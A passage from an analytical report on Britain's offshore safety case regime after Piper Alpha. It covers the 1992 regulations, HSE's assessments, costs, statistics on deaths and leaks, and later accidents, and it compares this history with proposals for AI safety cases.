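In 1997, a Scottish judge in a civil case over compensation ruled that two workers had been negligent, one in fitting the metal disc and the other in restarting the pump. Both had died in the disaster, and many of the victims' families objected to the ruling. The judge's conclusion about blame was much narrower than Cullen's criticism of Occidental's whole system, but the two are compatible because the court had to decide who was legally liable for the money. Occidental never faced criminal charges.

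Paterson accepts that the Department of Energy had a potential conflict of interest, but he gives more weight to the limits of what regulators could know. Oil companies understood their technology much better than officials did and kept changing it, so a government that tried to write detailed rules had no realistic hope of keeping up. On this view, even an honest and well-staffed inspectorate would have struggled, and regulators are most useful when they look for risks that a company is failing to see.

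His account explains the eight-year delay in writing the regulations better than the labour historians' account does, unless officials were delaying on purpose. It explains Occidental's conduct less well, because the company had a report on the danger from its gas pipelines two years before the disaster and an audit finding about its fire pumps, so ignorance was not its main problem. But the regulator may have lacked this information, and a duty to disclose it in a safety case would have helped with that.

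If Paterson is right, Cullen's reforms should improve safety a good deal by making companies explain their hazards to a specialist regulator. Woolfson and Whyte's interpretation implies that the improvement will last only as long as workers can safely complain and the regulator can resist pressure to save the industry money. Cullen did recommend that operators and the regulator encourage workers' involvement in safety, so he did not treat it as a matter for experts alone. HSE later evaluated the 1992 regulations, as it normally does with major new legislation, though this meant judging a system that it ran itself.

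The industry welcomed the report, and UKOOA pointed out that it had proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator. A supporter of safety cases can take this as a sign that the companies had learned from the disaster, while a critic like Woolfson would see a reason to examine more closely what they expected to gain.

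## The offshore regime of 1992 beyond the safety case document

The safety case was one part of a regime that ministers and HSE assembled between 1989 and 1996. They also built up a new inspectorate, required operators to fit valves to their pipelines, gave workers' representatives new rights and issued three sets of supporting regulations. At the companies researchers surveyed, preparing the safety case documents accounted for only about a seventh of what the safety case regulations cost. Most of the rest went on physical changes to platforms and rigs.

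### The Act and the regulations

The Offshore Safety Act 1992 extended the purposes of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to the safety of offshore installations and pipelines, including their dismantling. HSE had spent its first year offshore enforcing the law on behalf of the Employment Department. As Barrell explained, the new Act let HSE enforce the law in its own right. It also brought the old offshore laws under the 1974 Act so that ministers could replace them with goal-setting regulations, which they finished doing only in 1996. In the meantime, operators had to write safety cases while many of the old detailed rules still applied.

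*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993 and covered both the operators of fixed platforms and the owners of mobile rigs. A new fixed platform needed one case at the design stage and another before it started operating. The regulations also required cases for abandoning a fixed platform and for combined operations, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform. A platform's case had to describe any dangerous pipeline connected to it, but pipelines needed no case of their own. Some managers of drilling companies thought the regulations were a response to a fire on a large production platform and had little to do with drilling.

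The operator had to demonstrate, as it does today, that it had adequate management and was controlling every major accident hazard. It also had to arrange regular audits of the management system by people outside the normal chain of command.

Barrell defended formal acceptance against the objection that it went further than the onshore rules. He replied that it would be inconsistent for the authorities to demand a demonstration of safety and then not decide whether they had received one. He also thought offshore workers should have the extra assurance because they were isolated and unusually vulnerable if an accident escalated.

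Once HSE had accepted a case, the operator had to follow the procedures in it. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* gave two defences to an operator prosecuted for departing from a procedure. The operator could prove that following the procedure would have been less safe in the circumstances and that it had no time to revise the case. Or it could prove that someone else had failed to co-operate, provided it had taken all reasonable precautions itself. Revisions worked much as they do now, except that the operator also had to resubmit the case every three years.

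### How HSE assessed the first cases

Owners and operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their safety cases. After 30 November 1995 they could not operate without an accepted one. Barrell warned in Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* that a company that submitted late might have to stop operating, because HSE might not finish assessing its case in time.

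HSE received 216 cases by the first deadline. It assessed 64 of them first so that every company could learn early what the assessors wanted and correct its other cases. Hudson (1994), writing from inside HSE, described the common faults in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. Different people, including consultants, had often written different sections, and many cases did not connect the hazards they identified with the improvements they proposed. The regulations required "suitable and sufficient" numerical risk assessment, which some companies interpreted as requiring none. In some early cases, companies tried to justify an inadequate refuge by saying that the crew could wear breathing apparatus after a major fire.

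Assessors put their serious concerns in "issue notes". A Level 1 note meant that HSE would not accept the case until the company had resolved the issue, and a Level 2 note meant that it might not. By March 1995 HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a small sample of cases, about 10% of issue notes led to tangible improvements, and the rest ended with a clearer explanation or more information. HSE argued that this understated its influence, because a company that expected close questioning had good reason to make improvements before submitting its case. This is plausible, but HSE admitted that the effect was hard to quantify.

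If HSE's offshore division rejected a case, the company could ask the Executive, the body at the head of HSE, to review the decision. HSE refused none of the cases for existing installations, but at least one rig left British waters without a formal refusal. HSE had told its owner that the case did not show that the risks were tolerable and that the owner had not committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. This is some evidence that HSE bargained hard, at least with owners whose rigs could work elsewhere.

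HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by the end of March 1995, but it had accepted 89 by then. It accepted another 136 in the eight months before the final deadline. Assessors had simplified their procedures in the meantime, and lessons from the first 64 cases should have improved later ones. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, wrote for HSE that operators could not possibly have completed every necessary improvement by the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a programme of future work. A platform could therefore have an accepted safety case before it had all the equipment that the case relied on.

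### The new inspectorate

HSE's offshore division began in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and Barrell was aiming for about 400 by April 1994. The government had promised to raise the offshore safety budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. Much of this expansion came before any company had to submit a safety case.

After HSE accepted a safety case, inspectors had to check that the platform matched it. Hudson described one that did not. The operator had relied on the original drawings to claim that the platform would let the pressure of an explosion escape, but years of modifications and new plant cast doubt on the claim. HSE had accepted the case before anyone noticed. By 1996 HSE was using each accepted case to draw up a rolling three-year inspection plan for the installation.

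The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), an American study comparing several countries' rules, put HSE's offshore staff at about 125, who oversaw some 300 production facilities and 20 mobile units. This is far below Barrell's target, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. In 2015 HSE carried out 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations. It found more than 750 failures to comply and issued formal notices in 35 instances, as it usually preferred to settle the problem with the operator. HSE charges operators for the hours it spends reviewing their safety cases and inspecting their installations.

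### Valves, supporting regulations and independent checks

The Department of Energy made the first important new rules in 1989, the year before Cullen reported. They required emergency shutdown valves so that a crew could cut its platform off from the fuel in the pipelines. Nineteen companies spent £465 million on these valves between 1988 and 1992, about two thirds of it by the end of 1990, weeks after Cullen's report. The industry therefore made one of its most expensive changes under a fixed rule from the department that was about to lose responsibility for safety.

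Three sets of regulations followed to support the safety case:

- The fire, explosion and emergency response regulations of 1995 require operators to provide for a safe evacuation, among other things. HSE's code of practice adds that there should normally be enough lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board. A platform with 120 people would need 180 places.
- The management and administration regulations of 1995 cover the running of an installation, including the appointment of its manager, records of who is on board, and permits to work.
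- The design and construction regulations of 1996 cover the strength of the structure and the control of wells.

According to the National Academies, an operator that follows the guidance on evacuation counts as complying with the regulation. It may argue for a different standard, but following HSE's figure is easier and legally safer. This helps explain why the managers HSE surveyed in 1995 worried so much about a return to prescription. They mostly complained about the fire regulations and the code of practice, and one thought the supporting regulations threatened to dilute the safety case. Some of the new rules also came from a source other than Cullen. According to their *Explanatory Note*, the 1996 regulations implemented parts of a European directive on the safety of workers in the drilling industries.

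The 1996 regulations also changed how outsiders checked equipment. Since 1974, an approved body had inspected each installation against published guidance and then certified it. The new regulations replaced this with independent verification of the equipment most important to safety. Independent checking is older than offshore safety cases, but its present form arrived three years after them.

### What the industry paid

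HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to estimate the cost. They calculated that by the end of 1995 the industry would have spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on safety measures in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report. They attributed £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, near the bottom of HSE's forecast range.

The nineteen companies that supplied detailed figures reported that the safety case regulations cost them £971 million from 1992 to 1995. They spent £780 million on physical changes, including £202 million on temporary refuges and £121 million on moving or separating living quarters. Preparing and revising the cases cost £135 million. Extra safety training cost £10 million and better permit systems only £5 million, even though failures in the permit system had helped cause the disaster. The low spending on permits may not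 be a concern, since a new permit procedure costs far less than a new refuge.

These figures are rough. Companies found it hard to separate the effect of the regulations from changes they would have made anyway. Most also left out much of their managers' time, which the researchers thought might add about £100 million across the industry.

### Safety representatives and workers who complained

Regulations made in 1989 gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives. From 1993, management had to consult the representatives when preparing a safety case and give them a summary of it, including any promised remedial work and its dates. But operators do not have to accept the representatives' proposals. HSE's guidance on the present rules says only that operators must consider the proposals properly.

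Some workers distrusted the new approach. British and Norwegian union officials told the National Academies that workers were used to clear rules and had worried that companies would now set their own priorities and write plans workers could not evaluate. Detailed rules had given a worker something definite to point to in an argument with a supervisor, whereas a safety case could run to hundreds of pages of technical analysis. The officials said that regular consultation between companies, workers and regulators had since helped overcome this distrust.

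HSE's survey of 1,102 offshore workers in early 1995 suggests that the worry was reasonable. More than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases. Among safety representatives, 19% did not seem to know that management had a duty to consult them, and about a third felt inadequately informed about their installation's case. Many of the former representatives in the sample had served only before 1993, which may explain some of the ignorance. Of the workers who had received information about the regulations, 71% thought the amount was about right.

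Managers also found it hard to explain the numerical risk assessments to their crews. Onshore teams and consultants had produced much of the work, and the consultants left once HSE had accepted the case. HSE had to use its enforcement powers at least once to make an operator pass on hazard information, as the operator had promised in its safety case.

Fear of victimisation weakens consultation, and Whyte names it as one reason workers in the industry held back. Parliament addressed this in March 1992 with a separate law, the Offshore Safety (Protection against Victimisation) Act, which followed one of Cullen's recommendations. The Act made it unfair to dismiss someone for acting as a safety representative or safety committee member, and it also covered penalties short of dismissal. Barrell, describing the Act to the industry, said that nobody should suffer for raising a genuine concern. The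 Act was narrower than that, because it protected people who held a safety post and did not cover ordinary workers who complained.

### The revisions of 2005 and 2015

New regulations made in 2005 came into force in April 2006. *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the main changes. A safety case would now last for the life of the installation, with a thorough review at least every five years instead of resubmission every three. HSE gained the power to suspend a case. Operators also had to summarise in the case how they had consulted safety representatives. The three-yearly resubmissions probably ended because of the paperwork, which managers had complained about in 1995 and HSE had promised to reduce.

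A shorter design notification replaced the design safety case. HSE had found that design cases often arrived too late to influence the project, because a company could not describe a design in detail until most of it was settled. An AI regulator that wanted a full safety case before training began could have the same problem.

The 2015 regulations implemented the European Union's Offshore Safety Directive, which the National Academies describe as an attempt to standardise regulation across member states. The Union adopted the directive in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Safety cases must now also cover equipment critical for protecting the environment. The five-yearly review remains, and HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that revising a case after a material change does not restart the five years, so an operator that makes frequent changes must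 still re-examine the whole argument on schedule.

### Which components the AI texts mention

The table compares the offshore regime with the seven AI texts. "Omitted" means none of the seven mentions the component when describing how other industries use safety cases. The last column gives examples of similar measures that these authors, or the Commons committee, want for AI.

| Component | In the AI texts' accounts of other industries | Similar proposal for AI |
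|---|---|---|
| Written safety case | All except Wasil and colleagues, who discuss related practices | All seven, in some form |
| Goals in place of fixed rules | Buhl, Habli and Feakins, each with colleagues | Flexible arguments (Buhl and colleagues) |
| Assessment by a regulator | Omitted | Clymer and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
| No operation without an accepted case | Omitted | Documentation before training continues (OpenAI) |
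| Revision throughout the installation's life | Omitted | One argument for a system's whole life (Feakins and colleagues) |
| New regulator with specialist inspectors | Omitted | |
| Elected safety representatives | Omitted | |
| Protection from victimisation | Omitted | |
| Independent verification of equipment | Omitted | Verification of companies' safety claims (Commons committee) |
| Supporting regulations | Omitted | "Hard standards" (Clymer and colleagues) |
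| Valve rules made before safety cases | Omitted | |
| Cost and transition period | Omitted | |

An author who has only one sentence for the history could not list all of this. Habli and colleagues had more room, and they cite Cullen's report, which covers several of the missing components.

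## Whether the offshore regime reduced major accidents

Far fewer people die on British offshore installations than in the decade before Piper Alpha, serious leaks are rarer, and no platform or rig has since burned or sunk with a comparable loss of life. The safety case regime probably deserves some of the credit. Nobody has shown how much, because disasters were rare even before 1988 and several other things changed at about the same time.

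### Deaths and injuries

The fourth claim of the standard account is about major accidents, but most offshore statistics cover everyday injuries and deaths. A good record on everyday harm does not guarantee a good record on major accidents. In 1986, two years before the Piper Alpha fire, three people died offshore, fewer than in any of the previous twelve years, according to Hansard's *Energy industries fatalities*.

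Everyday deaths offshore have fallen a long way. Hansard's *North Sea installations* (1990) lists 78 deaths from 1978 to 1987, or about eight a year, while HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) lists four in the whole decade from 2012 to 2021. A smaller workforce can't explain this roughly twentyfold fall, because the equivalent of about 22,000 full-time workers were still offshore in 2021 and the industry never employed twenty times that number. HSE's report for 2024, as summarised in Moore's *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025), recorded no deaths that year and two in the past decade.

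HSE's totals include diving and work on wells and pipelines but exclude helicopter flights, which the Civil Aviation Authority oversees. The totals can therefore be low in a year when many people died. In April 2009 a helicopter returning from a platform crashed and killed 16 people, but the trade magazine HSM correctly reported that no worker had died in activities regulated by HSE in 2009/10.

Serious injuries have also become less common, though less steadily. The combined rate of deaths and major injuries was 310 per 100,000 workers in 2002/03, according to Rigzone's *UK Releases Offshore Health & Safety Statistics for 2003/04*. It had fallen to 106 by 2008/09 but rose to 192 the following year. That rise came from only 20 extra major injuries, so a single year's rate is weak evidence of a trend. HSE changed its reporting rules in October 2013, which makes rates from before and after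 the change hard to compare. In HSE's later series, the rate of the more serious non-fatal injuries fell from 164 per 100,000 workers in 2012 to 74 in 2021.

The rates also depend on the estimate of workforce size. A tax authority survey found 18,793 people in the offshore workforce in 2003/04. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, which covers the same period, gives about 28,000. For the same number of injuries, the second figure produces an injury rate a third lower than the first.

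### Leaks that could ignite

A hydrocarbon release is an escape of oil, gas or a similar substance. Operators must report a release to HSE if it causes a fire or explosion, needs action to prevent one, or could kill or seriously injure someone. HSE grades each release as minor, significant or major, using definitions it agreed with the industry. Most leaks never ignite, but Piper Alpha began with one, so the number of releases is a better guide to the risk of disaster than the number of injuries.

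The table combines HSE's figures with figures that HSM and SHP's *First fatalities for five years dampen offshore safety improvements* took from HSE's announcements. The last two rows come from HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), whose figures are unvalidated.

| Year | Significant and major leaks | Major leaks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 | |
| 2008/09 | 61 | |
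| 2009/10 | 85 | |
| 2011/12 | 52 | |
| 2012 | 47 | 8 |
| 2016 | 30 | 2 |
| 2018 | 26 | 6 |
| 2021 | 16 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 19 | 0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because HSE switched from financial years to calendar years and changed how it counts spills of substances such as diesel. It listed these spills separately from the graded leaks in its figures for 2012 to 2021, but included them with the graded leaks for 2024 and 2025. Four of the 19 serious leaks in 2025 involved diesel, hydraulic oil or lubricating oil. The fall since 2001/02 is still too large for changes in counting to explain.

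Some of the fall in leaks reflects falling production, since a platform that handles less oil and gas has less to leak. HSE adjusts for this and reports the same rate for 2012 and 2021, 67 leaks for every million barrels produced per day (counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil). However, the 2021 figure appears to include 22 spills of a kind that the 2012 figure leaves out, and without them the 2021 rate would be about 51. The rate for significant and major leaks alone fell from about 30 to about 12. These two comparisons support the claim of improvement, although HSE's published rate alone shows none.

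A leak's grade depends on more than its size. In May 2025 nearly seven tonnes of gas escaped from the Golden Eagle platform, and the leak counted as minor. In February 2026 half a tonne of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists this as the only major leak among 17 releases in the first three months of that year.

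HSE has not treated the trend as reassuring. In 2018, it warned operators that some recent leaks had come "perilously close to disaster", according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. There were six major leaks that year, the most since 2013.

### The claim of a 90% fall

In one version of the success story, Britain's offshore fatality rate fell by 90% between 1988 and 2018. The official death counts for those two years don't match that figure. They fell by 100%, from 173 in 1988 (167 of them from Piper Alpha) to none in 2018.

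Any percentage fall measured from 1988 is misleading. Three people died in 1989, 98% fewer than the year before, although Cullen had not yet reported and no offshore operator had submitted a safety case. If deaths had returned to their average for the ten years before the disaster and stayed there, they would still have been 95% below the 1988 level. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an extreme result is usually followed by a more ordinary one regardless of what anyone does.

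The 90% figure appears in the regime's early history as a forecast. HSE recalled in its 1995 evaluation that, before the 1992 regulations, its economists had predicted that better equipment would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90% within three years. People may have later repeated this forecast without its date, so that it was mistaken for a result, but the matching number is the only evidence of a link.

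A fairer comparison, between the decade before Piper Alpha and a recent decade, also shows a fall of about 95%, from 78 deaths to four. This is good evidence that offshore work has become safer day to day, and it doesn't depend on figures from 1988. It is little help in judging whether disasters have become less likely, because neither decade includes one like Piper Alpha.

### Two disasters in 57 years

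Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are too rare for ordinary statistics. Britain seems to have had two accidents on platforms or rigs that killed ten or more people: the loss of Sea Gem in 1965, in which 13 people died (Hansard, 1975), and Piper Alpha. Most other fatal offshore accidents killed one or two people. There had already been 111 fatal accidents by December 1981, according to Hansard's *North Sea fatal accidents* (1981).

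Since the safety case regulations took effect in 1993, no accident on a British installation has killed ten people. It is possible to work out how surprising this would be if nothing had improved:

- The years from 1965 to 1988 make 24, and those from 1993 to 2025 make 33, for a total of 57.
- If the risk was the same every year, a disaster was equally likely to happen in any of the 57. The chance that it fell in the first 24 was 24 divided by 57, or 42%.
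- The chance that both disasters fell in the first 24 was 42% of 42%, or about 18%.

So even if the regime had achieved nothing, the chance of a record this good would have been about 18%, or 42% counting only Piper Alpha.

Even the 18% makes the record look better than it should, because the two periods were chosen after the fact. The first period begins in the year of one disaster and ends in the year of the other. Piper Alpha also caused the change of regime, so it had to fall in the earlier period.

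The growth of the industry makes the quiet period after 1993 harder to attribute to luck, because more platforms should mean more chances of a disaster. There were 55 fixed platforms in 1978, 141 in 1989 and about 250 by 2007. If this growth made each later year three times as risky as an earlier one, the chance that both disasters would fall in the first period would drop from 18% to about 4%. The factor of three is invented, and it may be too high, since many of the newer platforms normally have nobody on board.

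The count also depends on whether helicopter flights to and from platforms are part of the offshore industry. If they are, the 2009 crash puts at least one disaster in the later period. A supporter of the regime can reasonably exclude the crash, because a platform's safety case can't prevent a helicopter crash, but should then avoid claiming that offshore work as a whole has had no disasters.

On balance, the record is weak evidence that platform disasters became less likely, and it does not show what caused any decline.

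### What the evaluations measured

HSE's 1995 evaluation came closest to measuring the risk of disaster. HSE staff took 13 safety cases in which the operator had calculated each worker's yearly chance of being killed, before and after its planned improvements, and multiplied these chances by the number of workers. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from four a year before the improvements to 1.19 after them, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

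These were predictions by the operators and their contractors, and operators had not finished all the work. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the whole industry would have expected about 50 deaths a year. The actual average from 1978 to 1989 was 21, including Piper Alpha. Either the sample contained some unusually dangerous platforms or the calculations overstated the risk. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is fair if the errors affected both figures equally, but an operator that exaggerated its original risk would also have exaggerated its progress.

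HSE also acknowledged that companies were rebuilding the three old platforms partly for commercial reasons, and that some of the reduction came from reorganising production. The evaluation concluded that the safety case regulations were unlikely to be the only cause.

In the same evaluation, nine of the 21 companies surveyed acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave more credit to Cullen's report. Managers expected fewer accidents eventually, but most saw this as a long-term effect that nobody could separate from other causes. Among workers, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. Their confidence is a weak measure of safety, though, particularly as many of them misunderstood who wrote the cases.

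In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on safety case regimes for HSE. The review covered the regimes' perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it could add to what HSE knew about people's opinions of them but could not measure any effect on accidents.

HSE later ran a three-year inspection programme on ageing equipment, in which inspectors visited about 40% of the 250 or so platforms in British waters. In November 2007 HSE announced that nearly 60% of installations fell short of the desired standard for the physical condition of their plant, according to the trade publication Offshore Technology. Steve Walker of HSE said that some installations were good and that standards varied even within a single company.

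This finding counts against treating an accepted safety case as proof that a platform is safe. By 2007, the rule that no installation could operate without an accepted case had been fully in force for more than a decade. A case typically assumes that valves, alarms and fire walls will work, which depends on maintenance long after the assessor has reviewed the case. However, HSE's inspectors found and publicised the deterioration, as a working regulator should.

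In the most ambitious statistical study, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the number, type, age and location of installations and for water depth. In their main model, leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They interpret the decline as a sign of companies' and the regulator's commitment to the principles of the safety case regime.

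The study can't support much of that interpretation. Its figures begin after the regulations took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison, and it includes no other country. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once the model included the oil price. A model that estimated each year separately showed almost no change from 1995 to 2004, with most of the decline after 2005. If writing the first safety cases had prevented many leaks, one would expect an earlier fall. The same model also puts leaks in 2011 at nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's counts and suggests a problem with the data for that year.

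In 2018, a National Academies committee examined regulation in Britain, Norway and the United States to illustrate the choices available to a government. The committee read regulations and met regulators, companies and union officials, but the National Academies explain that they did not intend to compare the regimes' effectiveness. Their report is a useful source on how the British system works, but it is not evidence that the system prevents accidents.

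### Norway and the United States

Norway offers the most useful comparison because its companies work in the same sea. It also sets goals for operators, but it has no equivalent of the British rule that a platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Norway's worst offshore disaster came in 1980, when the accommodation rig Alexander L. Kielland capsized and 123 people died. No accident on a Norwegian installation since then has killed nearly as many people. Britain, which adopted safety cases, is therefore not the only country to have gone a long time without another disaster on that scale, although two countries with one such disaster each make a very small sample.

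Norway's regulator, Havtil, uses near misses to track the risk of major accidents, which is better than waiting for disasters. Its *RNNP 2024 summary report* includes a "total indicator for major accidents", which combines leaks and other near misses, weighted by how many people each could have killed. The report covers injuries to individual workers separately. HSE's annual report has no such indicator, so comparing the two countries would mean matching figures that their regulators collect differently.

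In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and leading to calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive rules with something closer to the British regime, as Paterson describes. The disaster doesn't show that the British regime was safer, because one accident is too little evidence to judge American law, just as Piper Alpha alone is too little to judge British law before 1988. The Gulf also had many more platforms than British waters. Acheampong and colleagues cite American research in which large platform complexes were over 12 times as likely as smaller ones to have an accident or spill, and other work linking incidents to deep water. A fair comparison would have to adjust for platform size and water depth.

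Injury rates are also hard to compare across countries. The law firm CMS noted in *Oil & Gas UK publish their first ever annual health and safety report* that Britain had fewer injuries leading to lost working time than the international average, but that some countries did better. It advised caution with such comparisons because countries require companies to report different things.

British safety cases may also have affected the countries Britain would be compared with. Of the 16 oil companies in HSE's survey, 15 said in 1995 that the regulations had benefited their operations abroad, and three large ones had applied the approach worldwide. If this reduced accidents in other countries too, a comparison would understate the British regime's effect.

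### Other explanations for the improvement

Apart from the safety case's written argument, the most obvious explanation for any reduction in major accidents is the physical changes made after Piper Alpha. Shutdown valves, blast walls and refuges all limit the harm from a fire. An industry representative told Drilling Contractor (2018) that these improvements were required by regulations on design, fire and pipelines, which were separate from the safety case regulations. Operators had fitted most of the first shutdown valves before the safety case regulations existed.

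These changes could have prevented a second Piper Alpha without reducing the number of leaks. A valve that shuts off a pipeline can keep a small fire from destroying the platform, but it doesn't stop flanges from leaking. Leak counts therefore probably underestimate how much the risk of disaster has fallen, especially the reduction from the changes that the safety case did least to bring about.

Fewer people are also in danger when something does go wrong. HSE noted in 1995 that companies were reducing crews and running more equipment remotely. A gas explosion on an empty platform can do expensive damage without killing anyone. Companies had a reason to cut crews regardless of the regime, since offshore workers are costly to employ.

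Newer platforms may also have contributed. The old platforms in HSE's sample had the most room for improvement, and many designs from the 1970s had weaknesses that engineers later recognised. However, Acheampong and colleagues found that installations between 10 and 20 years old leaked more than those under five, while those over 20 did not leak significantly more than those under five.

By one rough measure, the industry was already becoming safer before the disaster. Deaths fell from about 12 a year for every 100 fixed platforms in 1978 to 1982 to about eight in 1983 to 1987. Some of the later improvement might therefore have happened even if the old regime had stayed in place.

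The timing of the fall in leaks suggests another cause. In September 1997, four years after the safety case regulations took effect, the industry's trade associations launched a campaign called Step Change in Safety because they were worried that earlier successes were not lasting. The campaign aimed to improve safety performance by 50%, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. HSE then set its own targets, which included cutting serious leaks from 113 in 2001/02 to no more than 60 in 2007/08. The industry missed that target, since the lowest number HSE had ever recorded was 61, in the following year. In 2010 Step Change in Safety set out to halve leaks by March 2013 and achieved a cut of 48%.

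Step Change in Safety's *Annual Update 2012* claims a 70% reduction in significant and major leaks since 1997. The organisation measures progress from its own founding, just as supporters of Cullen measure it from 1988. Leaks did fall faster once the industry and the regulator had set a numerical target and tracked it every year. Such targets are much closer to prescriptive regulation than to a flexible argument about each platform. A defender of the regime could answer that HSE knew which leaks to worry about partly because it had read the safety cases.

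### Defenders and sceptics

The best evidence that the safety case itself helped is what engineers changed after writing one or answering an assessor's questions about it. HSE listed examples in 1995. The owner of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised the danger of the whole mooring system failing. A rig owner agreed to add heat protection along the route from the refuge to the lifeboats. On another floating platform, HSE asked how the crew would recover from serious flooding, and the operator improved the power supply to the pumps. These changes address major accidents directly, and it is easy to see how the process led to them. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

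Even the newest installation in HSE's sample benefited. It began production in 1993, so its designers knew about Piper Alpha and probably about Cullen's recommendations, but its operator still identified improvements that it expected to cut each worker's yearly risk of death from about 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.4 in 1,000.

Defenders can also fairly say that critics ask for proof no regime could supply. Suppose platform disasters had been happening once every 12 years on average. With no improvement, the chance of going 33 years without one would be about 6%. It would be about 25% if the regime had halved the risk, and about 76% if it had cut the risk by 90%. A clean record fits a very effective regime best, but a moderately effective one would also produce it a quarter of the time, and Britain could still be unable to tell which it had after another 30 years.

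Other defences rely more on opinion. OE Digital's *Progress after Piper*, by two engineers at the consultancy GL Noble Denton, argues that goal-setting law forces operators to keep reducing risk as technology changes. It cites a survey by the consultancy in which 76% of industry professionals thought goal-setting regulation was the most effective kind. The consultancy was also helping governments write such laws, and companies may favour goal-setting because it leaves more decisions to them. The survey adds little to what HSE's managers had said in 1995.

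In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Rena Steinzor argued that America should not copy Britain's offshore regime after Deepwater Horizon. She describes the British system as relying on "one core mandate", the duty to write a safety case and keep it up to date. Many of the regime's admirers describe it the same way. If the improvement came mainly from valves, refuges and a larger inspectorate, a country that copied only the safety case requirement would miss most of the benefit, so on this point the evidence supports her caution.

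Woolfson, writing in the regime's early years, went further and denied that deaths and serious injuries had fallen significantly since Piper Alpha. The later figures show a fall in deaths, so that part of his claim no longer holds. He also accused the industry of "massaging" its injury statistics to keep the regulator away. If companies did this, the fall in reported injuries would overstate the real improvement, but underreporting is less likely to explain the fall in deaths, which are much harder to hide.

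His worry about relying on companies' own figures still applies. Moore reports that in 2024, a year with no deaths, HSE inspectors gave ratings of poor or worse in 30% of their 477 assessments of topics such as maintenance and control of work. Control of work includes the permit systems that failed on Piper Alpha.

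## Major accidents under established safety case regimes

A safety case required by law does not guarantee safety. Between 1999 and 2009, serious accidents struck a British railway, a North Sea platform, a fuel depot, a nuclear plant and an Australian oil well, all in industries where companies had to write safety cases or safety reports. In most of these accidents the company already knew about the hazard, but the equipment or procedure for controlling it had stopped working.

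### Which accidents count

An accident is evidence about a safety case regime only if the regime already applied when it happened. These five qualify, the last with a reservation:

- **Ladbroke Grove, 1999.** The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 covered both the owner of the track and the companies whose trains collided.
- **Brent Bravo, 2003.** The ban on operating a platform without a safety case accepted by HSE had been fully in force for almost eight years.
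- **Buncefield, 2005.** The depot held enough fuel to need a safety report under the regulations that replaced the 1984 chemical rules.
- **THORP, 2005.** This plant at Sellafield operated under a nuclear site licence, with its standard condition that the operator keep an adequate safety case.
- **Montara, 2009.** Australian law required safety cases for offshore facilities, including drilling rigs. But companies set out the design of a well in a separate plan, which went to a different authority.

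The 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, in the Australian state of Victoria, happened before the state required safety cases for such plants. It killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas for about two weeks. Victoria introduced the requirement on the advice of the royal commission that investigated the explosion. People often count Longford as an accident under a safety case regime, which is understandable because the Esso offshore platforms that supplied the plant already needed safety cases, and writers on safety cases often discuss the explosion. Treating it as a failure of safety cases is the same mistake as blaming them for Piper Alpha, which also happened before they were required.

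### The signal at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal, SN109, and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people. The government chose Cullen to lead the inquiry, and he reported in 2001.

SN109 was a well-known hazard. Drivers had passed it at red eight times since 1993, partly because overhead equipment made it hard to see. Railtrack, which owned the track and signals, had a procedure for convening a committee to examine the visibility of such signals. It repeatedly failed to do so for SN109, which Cullen blamed on incompetent management and an inadequate process.

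Thames Trains, the driver's employer, had considered fitting automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal. It decided not to after a study found that the cost outweighed the benefit. Two months before the crash, ministers had made regulations requiring a cheaper system across the network by the end of 2003. As with the pipeline valves after Piper Alpha, an important physical protection came from a fixed rule rather than a company's argument about its risks.

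The arrangements for checking safety cases were also weak. HSE accepted Railtrack's case, but Railtrack accepted those of the train companies, which were its paying customers. HSE's head at the time told the inquiry that the railway inspectors had lacked resources, had not pursued problems vigorously and had trusted the companies too much. From the end of 2000, before Cullen had reported, train companies had to send their cases to HSE.

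### The end of railway safety cases

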